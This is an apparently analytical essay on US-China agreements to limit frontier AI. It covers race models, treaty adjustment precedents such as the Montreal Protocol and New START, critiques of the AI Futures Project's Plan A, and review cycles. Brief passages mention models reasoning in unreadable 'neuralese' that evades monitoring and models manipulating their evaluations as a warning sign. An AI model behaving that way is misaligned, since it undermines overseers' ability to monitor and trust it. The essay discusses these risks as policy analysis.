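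Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as success gets closer. This is a problem for an AI agreement because publishing who is ahead would be fairly safe while everyone thought superintelligence was far away, but would become more dangerous as governments came to believe that a small lead would decide the race.

Their historical examples are suggestive but don't test the theory well. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 to its own 40. Better information might have prevented that rush, but learning the truth didn't stop the buildup, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Accurate information can also start a race, as when the launch of Sputnik showed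 the Americans that they were narrowly behind and set off the space race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race, but the case is a weak argument for secrecy because the result was a hidden nuclear arsenal.

Even a wide gap may not restrain a determined rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a state that is behind avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, provided the two sides are only moderately hostile or the state behind isn't very capable. China is certainly capable, and it is debatable whether its rivalry with the United States is only moderately hostile.

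### Who is ahead and who is keeping the rules

These models mostly don't contradict one another, because the players see different things in each. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state sees whether the other has kept a rule and can respond the following month. In the two race models, each sees how capable the other is and chooses its precautions once. There is no rule to break and no later round in which to punish anyone.

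Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous outcome, and warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust they require. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that information "plays a different role" when agreements are possible, because states can make their own behavior depend on what others do.

States could see whether a rival is complying with an agreement without seeing how capable its models are, and vice versa. The neutral data center in Harack and colleagues' scheme would show that a rival had obeyed the cap, but not how good its models were. Public benchmark scores show capability but not compliance. Governments today know much more about who is ahead than about what anyone is doing to stay ahead, so they have mostly the less helpful kind of visibility.

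*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence that people respond to a rival's conduct. In the experiment, 338 participants raced in pairs. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Players could see what their rival had done.

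The experiment did not support its two planned hypotheses, that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that a player's taste for risk would predict their choices. A later analysis found that an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe move in the next round. Weaker evidence showed that players who fell behind also took more risks. The players couldn't make agreements, and the risk fell only on the person who took it, so this is limited evidence about treaties. It does suggest that seeing a rival act safely can influence behavior as much as seeing it act unsafely.

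The repeated game is therefore the better model for an agreement with a clear limit, and faster detection should help. Plan A, which makes nearly all research public and so reveals both kinds of information, still faces three difficulties.

Knowing who is ahead changes the temptation to cheat. A state may read its rival's published research and realize that it is one step from a breakthrough nobody else has noticed. If that raises the payoff from secret cheating from 5 to 9, the longest safe delay in detection falls from 6.6 months to 2.7, as in the first table. Openness speeds up detection, but it can also make faster detection more necessary.

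Also, no rule covers a new practice at first. In Plan A's continual-learning story, the Americans could copy the Chinese discovery without breaking a promise while the two presidents argued about it. Until the ban exists, the two countries' situation is much more like the one in the race models. The parties could reduce the danger of a race by promising in advance to suspend any disputed practice while they negotiate. Each side could then check whether the other was keeping that promise, though it would also have an incentive to dispute whatever its rival was good at.

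Finally, Plan A deliberately lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and in the race models public information does the most harm when the gap between rivals is narrow. A narrow gap may also make some deals harder. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), rivals can avoid a race through a self-enforcing pact in which the leader shares some of its technical knowledge and the trailing state gives up one kind of technology in return. When the prize is large, this fails if the gap is too small. Under total transparency, the leader would also have handed over its knowledge at the start, so it would have less to offer when it later wanted a new limit.

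### If nobody can keep an algorithm secret

Plan A responds to much of this by arguing that openness changes what a company can win. In the race models, a team that cuts corners improves only its own score. But if every lab receives a new algorithm on the day one of them discovers it, the discoverer gains very little over the others.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of neuralese, in which models reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers would prefer that models kept reasoning in readable text, but each lab has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does it first. With open research, a lab could see that nobody else was seriously attempting it. If the lab went ahead anyway, its models would become harder to monitor, and it would immediately have to share any advantage it gained. Under filtered transparency, labs would again have a reason to explore neuralese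 in case a competitor did it first, and a lab that had made progress would also have a reason to persuade its government that neuralese was harmless.

The effect seems to run in this direction, but companies have reasons to do research even when they can't keep the results secret. In 2017, Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and other labs built an industry on it. A company with more chips or customers than its rivals can profit from an idea that everyone has. Companies would also compete more over whatever stays private, which under Plan A includes large datasets and the model weights.

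The argument applies less well to governments. A state that wants military superiority doesn't much care whether an algorithm brings in revenue, and it could use published algorithms in a covert project without publishing its own improvements. The loss of commercial rewards slows the companies that supply the technology, but governments still need a way to catch each other cheating.

Weaker rewards for research would also affect safety. Suppose a $10 million project would make AI models more reliable, and that improvement would be worth $4 million to each of twelve labs. A lab that kept the method secret would also win $12 million of business from its competitors, for a total gain of $16 million, so it would pay for the project. If it had to publish the method, it would gain only $4 million and wouldn't fund the project, even though the twelve labs together would have gained $48 million.

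Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when the risk of disaster depends on the precautions of both the winner and the loser. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the version where nobody knows anyone's capability and enmity is at its maximum, two states whose precautions count equally invest half as much in safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

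Openness might also discourage research that produces embarrassing results. Today, a lab that tests its models for deception can decide how to present the results. If it had to publish everything at once, it might prefer not to run the tests. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk, which it calls "safety theater".

The loss would be largest for safety work that also improves the product. Companies already have too little reason to fund work that only lowers the risk of global catastrophe, since most of the benefit goes to other people whether or not the companies publish. To encourage both kinds of work, regulators could require a convincing safety case before allowing a new model, so that labs would have to do the research to stay in business. Governments could also fund shared safety research with a levy on every frontier lab. Plan A's open access would let many more people do the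 work, but somebody would still have to pay for their computing time.

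## What treaty theory and past treaties say about adjustment

Two governments that would both rather accept a limit than race may still disagree about which limit to choose. Plan A's fourth premise is that they can settle such disputes before a new practice has spread too far to ban. No treaty limiting frontier AI exists yet, so this premise can't be tested directly, but states have revised many other agreements, and political scientists have studied why some are easier to revise than others.

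### Why states sign agreements that expire

In 1962, coffee-exporting countries wanted to keep the price of coffee up by giving each exporter a quota. Brazil and Colombia hoped to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that this dispute would have been intractable if the quotas had been permanent. The exporters instead signed an agreement with an expiry date, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last. The United States helped enforce the quotas because it feared that Latin American economies would collapse, but it probably wouldn't have joined a permanent cartel. The cooperation lasted about 25 years through a series of short agreements.

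Koremenos argues that uncertainty makes permanent terms risky. A state that can't predict who will gain from a deal in ten years may refuse to sign it, or may sign and later withdraw. To test this, Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. One group of coders judged how uncertain the future gains were, and a separate group recorded the terms. Uncertainty was high in 60% of the agreements, and more than half of all 234 had a limited duration. Koremenos had already found in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) that states use limited durations more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when doing so is very burdensome.

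These results show that drafters routinely plan for change, but they are weaker evidence that the plans work, because the sample contains only agreements that states signed.

AI is highly uncertain, so the theory favors short terms. But the parties also have to learn something before they renegotiate. In Koremenos's earlier model, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, states learn from experience how a deal divides the gains, then renegotiate it. This is less useful when results are noisy, meaning they vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the deal. Suppose that after a year under a 10²⁶ cap, American labs are further ahead of Chinese ones than before. The cap might have favored them, or they might have found a better algorithm that they would have found without it. If governments can't tell which happened, they will repeat the same arguments in the next round. Shared visibility would help because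 each side could see where the other's improvements came from.

States can also learn from unpleasant experiences. Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that states renegotiate investment treaties after learning what their promises mean in practice, for example when a foreign investor takes them to arbitration.

### Escape clauses

Another way to make an agreement flexible is to let a state suspend a promise temporarily. Almost every trade deal has an escape clause that lets a government protect a politically influential industry for a limited time if imports unexpectedly threaten it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade agreement, a government that used the clause had to compensate the exporting country or accept equivalent retaliation.

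Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why using an escape clause has to carry a penalty. Without one, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. In their model, a moderate penalty makes cooperation deeper and more durable. They also think escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because the original terms matter less if a state can get temporary relief from them.

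They mention that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no escape clause. One likely reason is that a government can remove a tariff more easily than it can undo a military advantage. A compute cap has the same problem. If the United States could pay a penalty to exceed the cap for three months, it would keep the model it had trained even after returning to the limit in the fourth month. An escape clause would make more sense for a rule about how AI is used. For instance, a government might run a forbidden kind of AI agent during an emergency and then switch it off.

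### Why a lasting deal is harder to strike

In the repeated game described earlier, patient states usually find it easier to keep an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that patience can also make it harder to reach one. In the model, two states first argue over which of two deals to adopt, then face the temptation to cheat. Each prefers a different deal, though both prefer either deal to none. The argument ends when one state gives in. The longer the deal will last, the more each state gains by waiting for the other to give in.

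Suppose the United States wants a cap of 10²⁶ operations and China wants 10²⁵. The side that gets its way receives 3 a year and the other receives 2, but both receive nothing until they agree. They discount the future at 10% a year. If the deal is permanent, getting the better terms is worth an extra 1 a year forever, or 10 in today's terms. Each side forgoes 2 a year by holding out instead of giving in, so it is willing to wait only if the other side has at least a 20% chance per year of giving in first (20% of 10 is 2). In the model's equilibrium, each side gives in at exactly that rate. The combined rate is 40% a year, so the average wait is two and a half years.

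If the deal lasts only two years, getting the better terms is worth just 1.8, so a side loses little by giving in, and the average wait falls to about five months. But when the deal expires, the two sides have the same argument again. The table uses an extension of Fearon's model in which the contest restarts each time a deal expires.

| How long each deal lasts | What the better terms are worth | Average wait for each deal | Share of time without a deal |
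|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 3 months | 19% |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 5 months | 18% |
| 10 years | 6.3 | 19 months | 14% |
| Permanent | 10 | 2.5 years | None after the first wait |

Short deals give the parties their first limit much sooner, which is very valuable if they think a dangerous model is only a year away. But in the long run, the parties would spend almost a fifth of their time with no limit.

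The parties could avoid a gap in protection by keeping the old limit in force until they agree on a new one, but then the side that prefers the old limit has no reason to hurry. With a compute cap, that is probably the side that wants looser rules, because better algorithms make the cap less restrictive as the talks continue.

Short deals also favor whichever side expects to be stronger at the next negotiation. If China thought it would catch up within two years, it might want a two-year deal while the United States wanted a ten-year one, and they would have to bargain over the length as well.

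Fearon's model allows only two possible deals. When states can also split the difference, some models predict immediate agreement and others still predict long delays. This matters for AI because some limits are easier to split than others. If one state wants a cap of 10²⁵ and another wants 10²⁶, an obvious compromise is about 3 × 10²⁵. A ban on continual learning is closer to a yes-or-no choice, although the parties could still allow small experiments or trade the ban for a concession elsewhere.

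Some of Fearon's cases bear directly on Plan A. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections, and the Americans used arms control talks largely for propaganda. In the 1960s satellites made it possible to count missiles. The two governments then bargained seriously, and the main obstacle to the first SALT agreement, signed in 1972, was who would concede on the numbers. Transparency may therefore make compliance easier to check but also expose disagreements over terms. If neither side could check a deal, neither would have much reason to fight over its terms, because it wouldn't expect the deal to hold.

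Deadlines sometimes helped, if everyone believed in them. In the Kennedy Round of GATT talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, they let three such deadlines pass. A frontier training run with a known start date might give two governments a believable deadline, provided the developer couldn't postpone it.

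Fearon admits these cases don't isolate the effect of patience. Trade rounds are also slow because they are complicated and because leaders need time to win over their own legislatures. But the cases make it hard to believe that states will agree promptly just because they can see what is going on and would all gain from a deal.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightened itself

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of an adjustable treaty. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The original text, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required developed countries to freeze their consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level in 1993 and 50%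 in 1998. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer.

The parties didn't expect these numbers to last, so they wrote down how to change them:

1. Starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties review the limits. Panels of experts first report on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
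3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote. Under the original rule, the countries in favor also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption.
4. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the formal notice. It binds every party, including any that voted against it, and nobody has to ratify it.

The consumption requirement stopped many small users from outvoting the large ones. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced it with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and developed countries. In practice, the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have encouraged some of them to compromise.

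They used the procedure almost immediately. The table shows how much a developed country could still consume in selected years, as a share of its 1986 consumption, under the original treaty, UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) and UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992).

| Year | Original treaty (1987) | London (1990) | Copenhagen (1992) |
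|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

(The London schedule dropped the small cut due in 1993, so it was briefly looser than the original. The Copenhagen schedule allowed exemptions for uses that the parties agreed were essential.)

The European Community had wanted a faster schedule in London. Its opening position was an 85% cut by 1995–96 and a complete phase-out by 1997, or at least before 2000, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. It accepted a slower schedule with a review in 1992, whose stated aim was to speed up the phase-out. At that review the parties set the phase-out for 1996, a year earlier than the Community had first asked for. The review eased Fearon's problem by lowering the stakes, since a party that lost the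 argument in 1990 had to live with the result for only two years before trying again.

The treaty also addressed stalling by scheduling cuts in advance, so the limits would tighten even if the parties agreed on nothing new. The 1998 cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A country that wanted looser limits therefore couldn't get them by dragging out the talks. A fixed compute cap loosens on its own, so delay would help such a country.

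### Why new chemicals took longer

The quick procedure applied only to chemicals already on the treaty's list. To control a new one, the parties had to adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The meetings in London and Copenhagen each produced both kinds of change. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The London Amendment, which added more CFCs and two industrial solvents, took effect in August 1992, at first for only some of the parties. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect after ten months, and UNEP's *The Copenhagen Amendment* (1992), which added two further groups of chemicals, took effect after nineteen.

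The delay can be much longer for a large country with a difficult legislature. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to control hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. They again had to use the amendment procedure, as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) records. The amendment took effect in 2019, but China didn't join until 2021 and the United States until 2022.

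Lowering a cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations is like tightening the limit on a chemical the Montreal Protocol already lists, while banning continual learning is like adding a chemical to the list. Plan A most needs quick agreement on new kinds of restriction like this ban, but adding a chemical is slow even under the Montreal Protocol.

Once a substance was on the list, though, the parties could change its limits through the usual adjustment procedure. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and many concern chemicals that the parties had added by amendment. An AI treaty could take the same approach by listing broad categories of training method at the start, most with no limits yet.

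### What made Montreal work

Good measurements helped. Each party reports how much of every controlled chemical it produces, imports and exports, and anyone can check the totals against measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen when they should have been falling. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped again. Measurements had also prompted the parties to act earlier. NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* connects the changes of 1990 and 1992 to observations confirming that the damage was getting worse.

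The cuts also had to be affordable, whatever the measurements showed. Companies found substitutes for most uses, often at lower cost than they had expected, and some CFC makers could profit from selling the replacements. Poorer countries had less reason to pay for the change, so the London Amendment created a Multilateral Fund to cover their agreed extra costs.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced trade penalties. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members and, later, exporting to them. According to UNEP's *Final Report*, a working group preparing for the London meeting considered bringing the export ban forward by two years "as an incentive" to join. The London Amendment then extended the penalties to newly added chemicals. A country could refuse the controls on one of these chemicals, but the others would then treat it as a non-member for trade in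 that chemical, even if it had ratified the original treaty.

Finally, CFCs mattered little to the balance of military power. Armed forces used halons, a related group of chemicals, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but replacing them didn't weaken any country much relative to others.

Even with these advantages, an adjustment takes about a year from formal proposal to effect, which would be slow for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, contrasts the slow, roughly linear depletion of ozone with the fast, exponential development of AI. Finke therefore thinks AI restrictions should already be in force while states work out the conditions for relaxing them. The ozone treaties, by contrast, began with a 1985 convention that promised research and cooperation but required no cuts.

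### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons list

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force since 1997, but its schedules, which list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, didn't include Novichoks.

The convention has a shortcut for changing the schedules. If its executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides. Either way, an approved change normally binds all members 180 days later, without ratification.

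The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, denied responsibility and proposed its own list. After Russia revised its list, the members adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The changes, the first ever made to the schedules, took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal.

Twenty months is quick for a treaty with 193 members, especially when one of them was accused of using the weapon. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. Chemists can describe a family of molecules precisely enough to determine which molecules belong to it. Novichoks had no commercial use, so no industry needed a substitute. And every member had already promised to give up chemical weapons, so the change didn't require any state to give up a weapon it admitted to having.

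The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears in its schedules. Novichoks were therefore already illegal as weapons in 2018, and the members only had to decide which ones to declare and inspect. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad prohibition with a list that is easier to change. It could prohibit releasing systems whose abilities can change after testing, as suggested earlier, and list the methods that labs would have to declare. However, it is much easier to tell whether someone has used a nerve agent as a weapon than whether an update has changed what an AI system can do.

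### The START commissions and the end of New START

The nuclear treaties are a closer match in one respect, because they bound two rivals on a matter both considered vital. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Each treaty had a commission where officials from both sides met privately to discuss complaints and practical problems.

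New START's commission could change technical details in the treaty's protocol without the amendment procedure, as long as the change didn't affect substantive rights or obligations. For example, the two sides could use it each year to agree on how many missile tests they would exchange flight data on. It could not change the main limit of 1,550 deployed warheads per side.

The commission also had a job similar to one Plan A would need. If one side believed the other was developing a new kind of long-range nuclear weapon, it could raise the matter there. Russia announced several new weapons in 2018. It accepted that the Avangard glide vehicle counted toward the limits, because it rode on a type of missile the treaty already covered, but it didn't accept that the treaty covered its nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo. The procedure worked when a new weapon fitted an existing category.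 For other weapons, the United States could raise the subject, but Russia didn't have to agree.

As relations worsened, even the routine work stopped. The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia called off a November 2022 meeting to discuss restarting them, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty. Finke notes that Russia justified this by accusing the United States of breaking the rules. The treaty permitted only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021. New START expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor.

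A lack of measurements didn't cause the failure, since each side had a detailed count of the other's missiles and launchers for most of the treaty's life. The commissions had helped the two governments carry out the bargain while both still wanted it, but they couldn't repair the relationship it depended on.

### The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own limits, so the parties do not have to agree on new ones. Every five years, each country submits a new plan for reducing its greenhouse gas emissions, and the plan should go further than the last one. The parties also review their collective progress every five years, beginning in 2023, so that each country can consider the results when it writes its next plan. Countries cannot vote to tighten another country's target, and they have no legal duty to achieve their own.

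This flexibility attracted almost every country in the world, but it hasn't produced much discipline. New plans were due in February 2025. By September only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one, according to Finke, though more did later that year. The United States has left the agreement, rejoined and left again.

The Paris Agreement has reasonably good measurements because countries report their emissions using shared methods. Clean energy has become much cheaper since 2015, which has probably done more than the review cycle to make tougher targets affordable. The treaty itself contains no trade penalties, and countries don't usually see their emissions as a source of military strength.

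Some people still want to use the Paris Agreement as a model. Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, proposes combining the flexibility of climate diplomacy with the discipline of nuclear control in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations). Countries would make commitments on AI and strengthen them regularly, while technical bodies would test the most dangerous systems and political bodies would impose consequences on countries that ignored their promises.

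But Paris is flexible partly because it does so little to enforce its targets. Governments may be willing to announce a new target every five years because nobody will punish them for missing it. With independent testing and penalties, they would bargain over each commitment much more carefully, and Fearon's problem would return. Five years is also far too long between reviews of an AI agreement. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a compute cap would become nearly 8,000 times looser in that time.

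### Which of these advantages AI has

The four agreements differ in most of the conditions that might make adjustment easier.

| Agreement | Shared measurements | Cheap substitutes | Penalties for staying out | Military stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Production reports and air samples | For most uses | Trade bans | Low |
| Chemical schedules, 2019 | Chemical structure | None needed | Limits on trade in listed chemicals | Low, because members had given up the weapons |
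| New START | Counts of warheads and launchers | None | None | Very high |
| Paris Agreement | Emissions reports | Increasingly | None | Low |
| A US-China AI agreement | Good for chips, poor for danger | For some practices | Possible, mainly against other countries | Very high |

Governments could probably agree on how to count chips and training compute, but they have no comparable way to measure how dangerous a model is. The ozone panels could show how a given cut in CFCs would affect the atmosphere, but a scientific panel on AI would have to predict what people and other AI systems might do with a model that doesn't exist yet. Also, unlike CFC emissions, a secret training run leaves no traces in the air for scientists in other countries to find.

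**Substitutes.** A government that wants more capable AI is unlikely to find a substitute for it, so accepting a general ceiling on capabilities will always mean giving up a lot. Accepting bans on particular practices could mean giving up much less. A lab forbidden to let its models reason in neuralese, which people can't read, can still have them reason in text. If continual learning is banned, a lab can retrain its model every few months, test it and release the new version. Governments have less to disagree about when the permitted method works nearly as well as the forbidden one. Inspectors and scientists should therefore look for a safer alternative as soon as they notice a worrying practice, because governments may not agree to a ban without one.

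This advantage may not last. If continual learning turned out to be far better than retraining, retraining would no longer be a good substitute just when the ban mattered most.

An AI agreement has an advantage when it comes to penalties, because so few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with ordinary economic sanctions, to pressure countries that stay out. They would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These measures might work as well as the Montreal Protocol's trade bans did, at least on countries that depend on imported chips.

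It would work less well on the United States and China themselves. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to threaten, although it could offer to lift the restrictions. China can retaliate by limiting exports of minerals that chipmakers need. Penalties that each side can match may keep both negotiating, but they don't determine whose preferred limit the two countries adopt.

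**Military stakes.** AI seems to differ most from ozone in its military importance. Palacio observes that the United States and China each believe that falling behind in AI would leave them vulnerable. Some individual practices might matter less to their armed forces, and a ban on one of those could pass, as the Novichok decision did. The ceiling on frontier capabilities is closer to New START's limit on warheads, which the two sides never changed. That limit still meant roughly the same thing after fifteen years, whereas a compute cap left unchanged for that long would become useless well before the end.

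## Review cycles and the rules for changing a limit

Before joining the Montreal Protocol, a country could find out exactly how the other members might tighten the limits. Plan A has no equivalent rules. When American and Chinese regulators disagree about a training practice, the two presidents argue until one gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, calls this only half a deal.

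### The missing decision procedure

The AI Futures Project explains in detail how each government would watch the other's chips, how each could destroy the other's data centers, and how national regulators would control companies, but the critic finds almost nothing about how the two governments would decide what those regulators should forbid. Under Plan A, the two sides would only be better informed when they started threatening each other, and the critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements normally give countries a way to settle disputes other than a test of strength. For instance, a small country can win a case against a large one at the World Trade Organization (WTO), even though it would lose a trade war.

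The critic also doubts that bargaining power leads to wise decisions. In the scenario, the governments agree to keep publicly released AIs bad at AI research and later to pause development. The critic can't tell whether the AI Futures Project predicts that powerful countries would choose this well or only hopes they would.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the co-authors had debated how much structure to include and still thought they had made the best choice. He said they would gladly adopt a better system of international governance if someone proposed one that worked. Even without one, he argued, open research and the mutual threat to data centers would significantly improve on the status quo, with countries handling disputes case by case.

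The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop countries from signing. The danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, but an official in Beijing or Washington who signed Plan A would certainly give a rival the power to cripple their country's economy. The rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centers. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are coming, but governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree to know whether an AI project had become dangerous.

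Kokotajlo and the critic are mostly answering different questions. Kokotajlo compares having Plan A in place with having no deal, and is probably right that two presidents would argue more usefully if both knew what the labs were doing. The critic asks whether the two countries would ever sign. Rivals do sign treaties that have no way to break a tie. New START's commission, for example, couldn't overrule either side, but both governments knew the treaty's main limit when they signed it. Under Plan A, they would have to sign without knowing the future limits or how those limits would be set.

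A court might not solve this. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The critic also suspects that Plan A lacks a procedure because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. That seems right about tie-breaking rules, but a procedure can be useful without one. It can set deadlines for replies, specify what evidence each side must provide, and determine which rule applies during the dispute.

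### How often to review a limit

At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. An agreement might slow this growth, so the table also shows growth at half the current pace, which is roughly what freezing the size of training runs might achieve.

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length at the current pace | Growth at half that pace |
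|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |
| 5 years | 100,000-fold | 320-fold |

The draft by Scher and colleagues schedules a conference of all members every three years. They chose that interval because AI changes faster than nuclear or biological weapons, whose main treaties are reviewed every five years, and they admit it may need to be shorter. A thousandfold increase in the length of tasks that models can do would take them from tasks of 27 hours to tasks that would take one person about fourteen years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last long enough for that, but a conference that met so rarely could not keep a limit up to date.

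The time between reviews is only part of the delay. A limit depends on measurements that are already old when it takes effect, and it then stays in force until a new one replaces it. Let *d* be the number of months from measurement to effect, and *r* the number of months between reviews. If the parties want task length to grow by no more than a factor of *m* over that whole period, they need

*r* + *d* ≤ 3.6 × log₂ *m*.

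If they can tolerate a fourfold increase, the right side is 7.2 months. If testing, negotiation and implementation take four months, 3.2 months remain, so they need a review roughly every quarter. At half the current pace, they could wait about ten months between reviews. A Montreal adjustment takes about a year from formal proposal to effect. At the current pace, that delay would use up even a tenfold allowance before the new limit began.

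Diplomats can't renegotiate a treaty every quarter, but they could agree on a formula and let technical staff apply it. A compute cap could fall automatically as algorithms improved, much as some pensions rise with inflation. If inspectors found that algorithms were improving sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ after one quarter; at twofold a year, it would fall to about 8.4 × 10²⁵. Unlike a fixed schedule of cuts, the formula wouldn't require the parties to guess the rate years ahead.

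Scher and colleagues have already designed a way to collect the evidence. Their treaty's technical body can test models that developers trained within the permitted range, partly to learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve, and the results inform changes to the thresholds. Results from smaller models may not carry over to larger ones, so the two sides would still argue about the estimate, but their argument would be about a measurement. The cap would keep falling under the formula during the dispute.

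Capability limits would need more care. If the human timings behind the measurements are off by a factor of 2.3, that error is larger than a quarter's growth in measured capability. The parties could avoid some of this problem by comparing each new model with an agreed older one on the same tasks, instead of writing a number of hours into the treaty.

### Warning signs between reviews

Even a quarterly review can come too late, because progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery just after a review could leave a cap badly out of date until the next review.

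An agreement can deal with this by naming events that lead to action whenever they happen. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, recommends negotiating when to brake instead of how fast AI should move. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks the two countries need to agree only on the catastrophes they both want to avoid. They would draw up a list of shared warning signs. If these showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified steps. Wagman suggests several possible signs:

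- AI systems do a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help.
- Models make increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations.
- Models move sharply toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.
- A developer's use of computing power rises unusually fast.
- Developers adopt practices that make increasingly autonomous systems much harder for people to follow.

Some scientists support the idea. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed early-warning thresholds for capabilities close to an agreed red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing, while those above it would need much stronger evidence of safety.

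The main attraction of an automatic response is that the parties agree on it before they know whose lab will trigger it. An American government might accept an automatic pause in 2029 that it would reject in 2031, when the pause would stop a particular American company.

Governments would still have to agree that a warning sign had appeared. They could measure a surge in computing power, but they would have to judge whether an attempt to manipulate an evaluation is "increasingly sophisticated". Rival governments could argue at length over a finding like METR's that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed a threshold. It would be safer to let a standing inspectorate raise the alarm, and to make the first consequence a short pause instead of a permanent ban.

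Warning signs also work better for dangers that people already know about. In Plan A's continual-learning story, the Chinese company's experiments might use too little computing power to cause a surge, and it has no finished model with a dangerous capability. The Americans could call continual learning a practice that makes AI harder to follow, but China's regulators could disagree. A better, broader trigger would require the parties to respond if inspectors report that a new method makes the existing safety tests unreliable. Continual learning clearly meets that condition because the model would change after testing.

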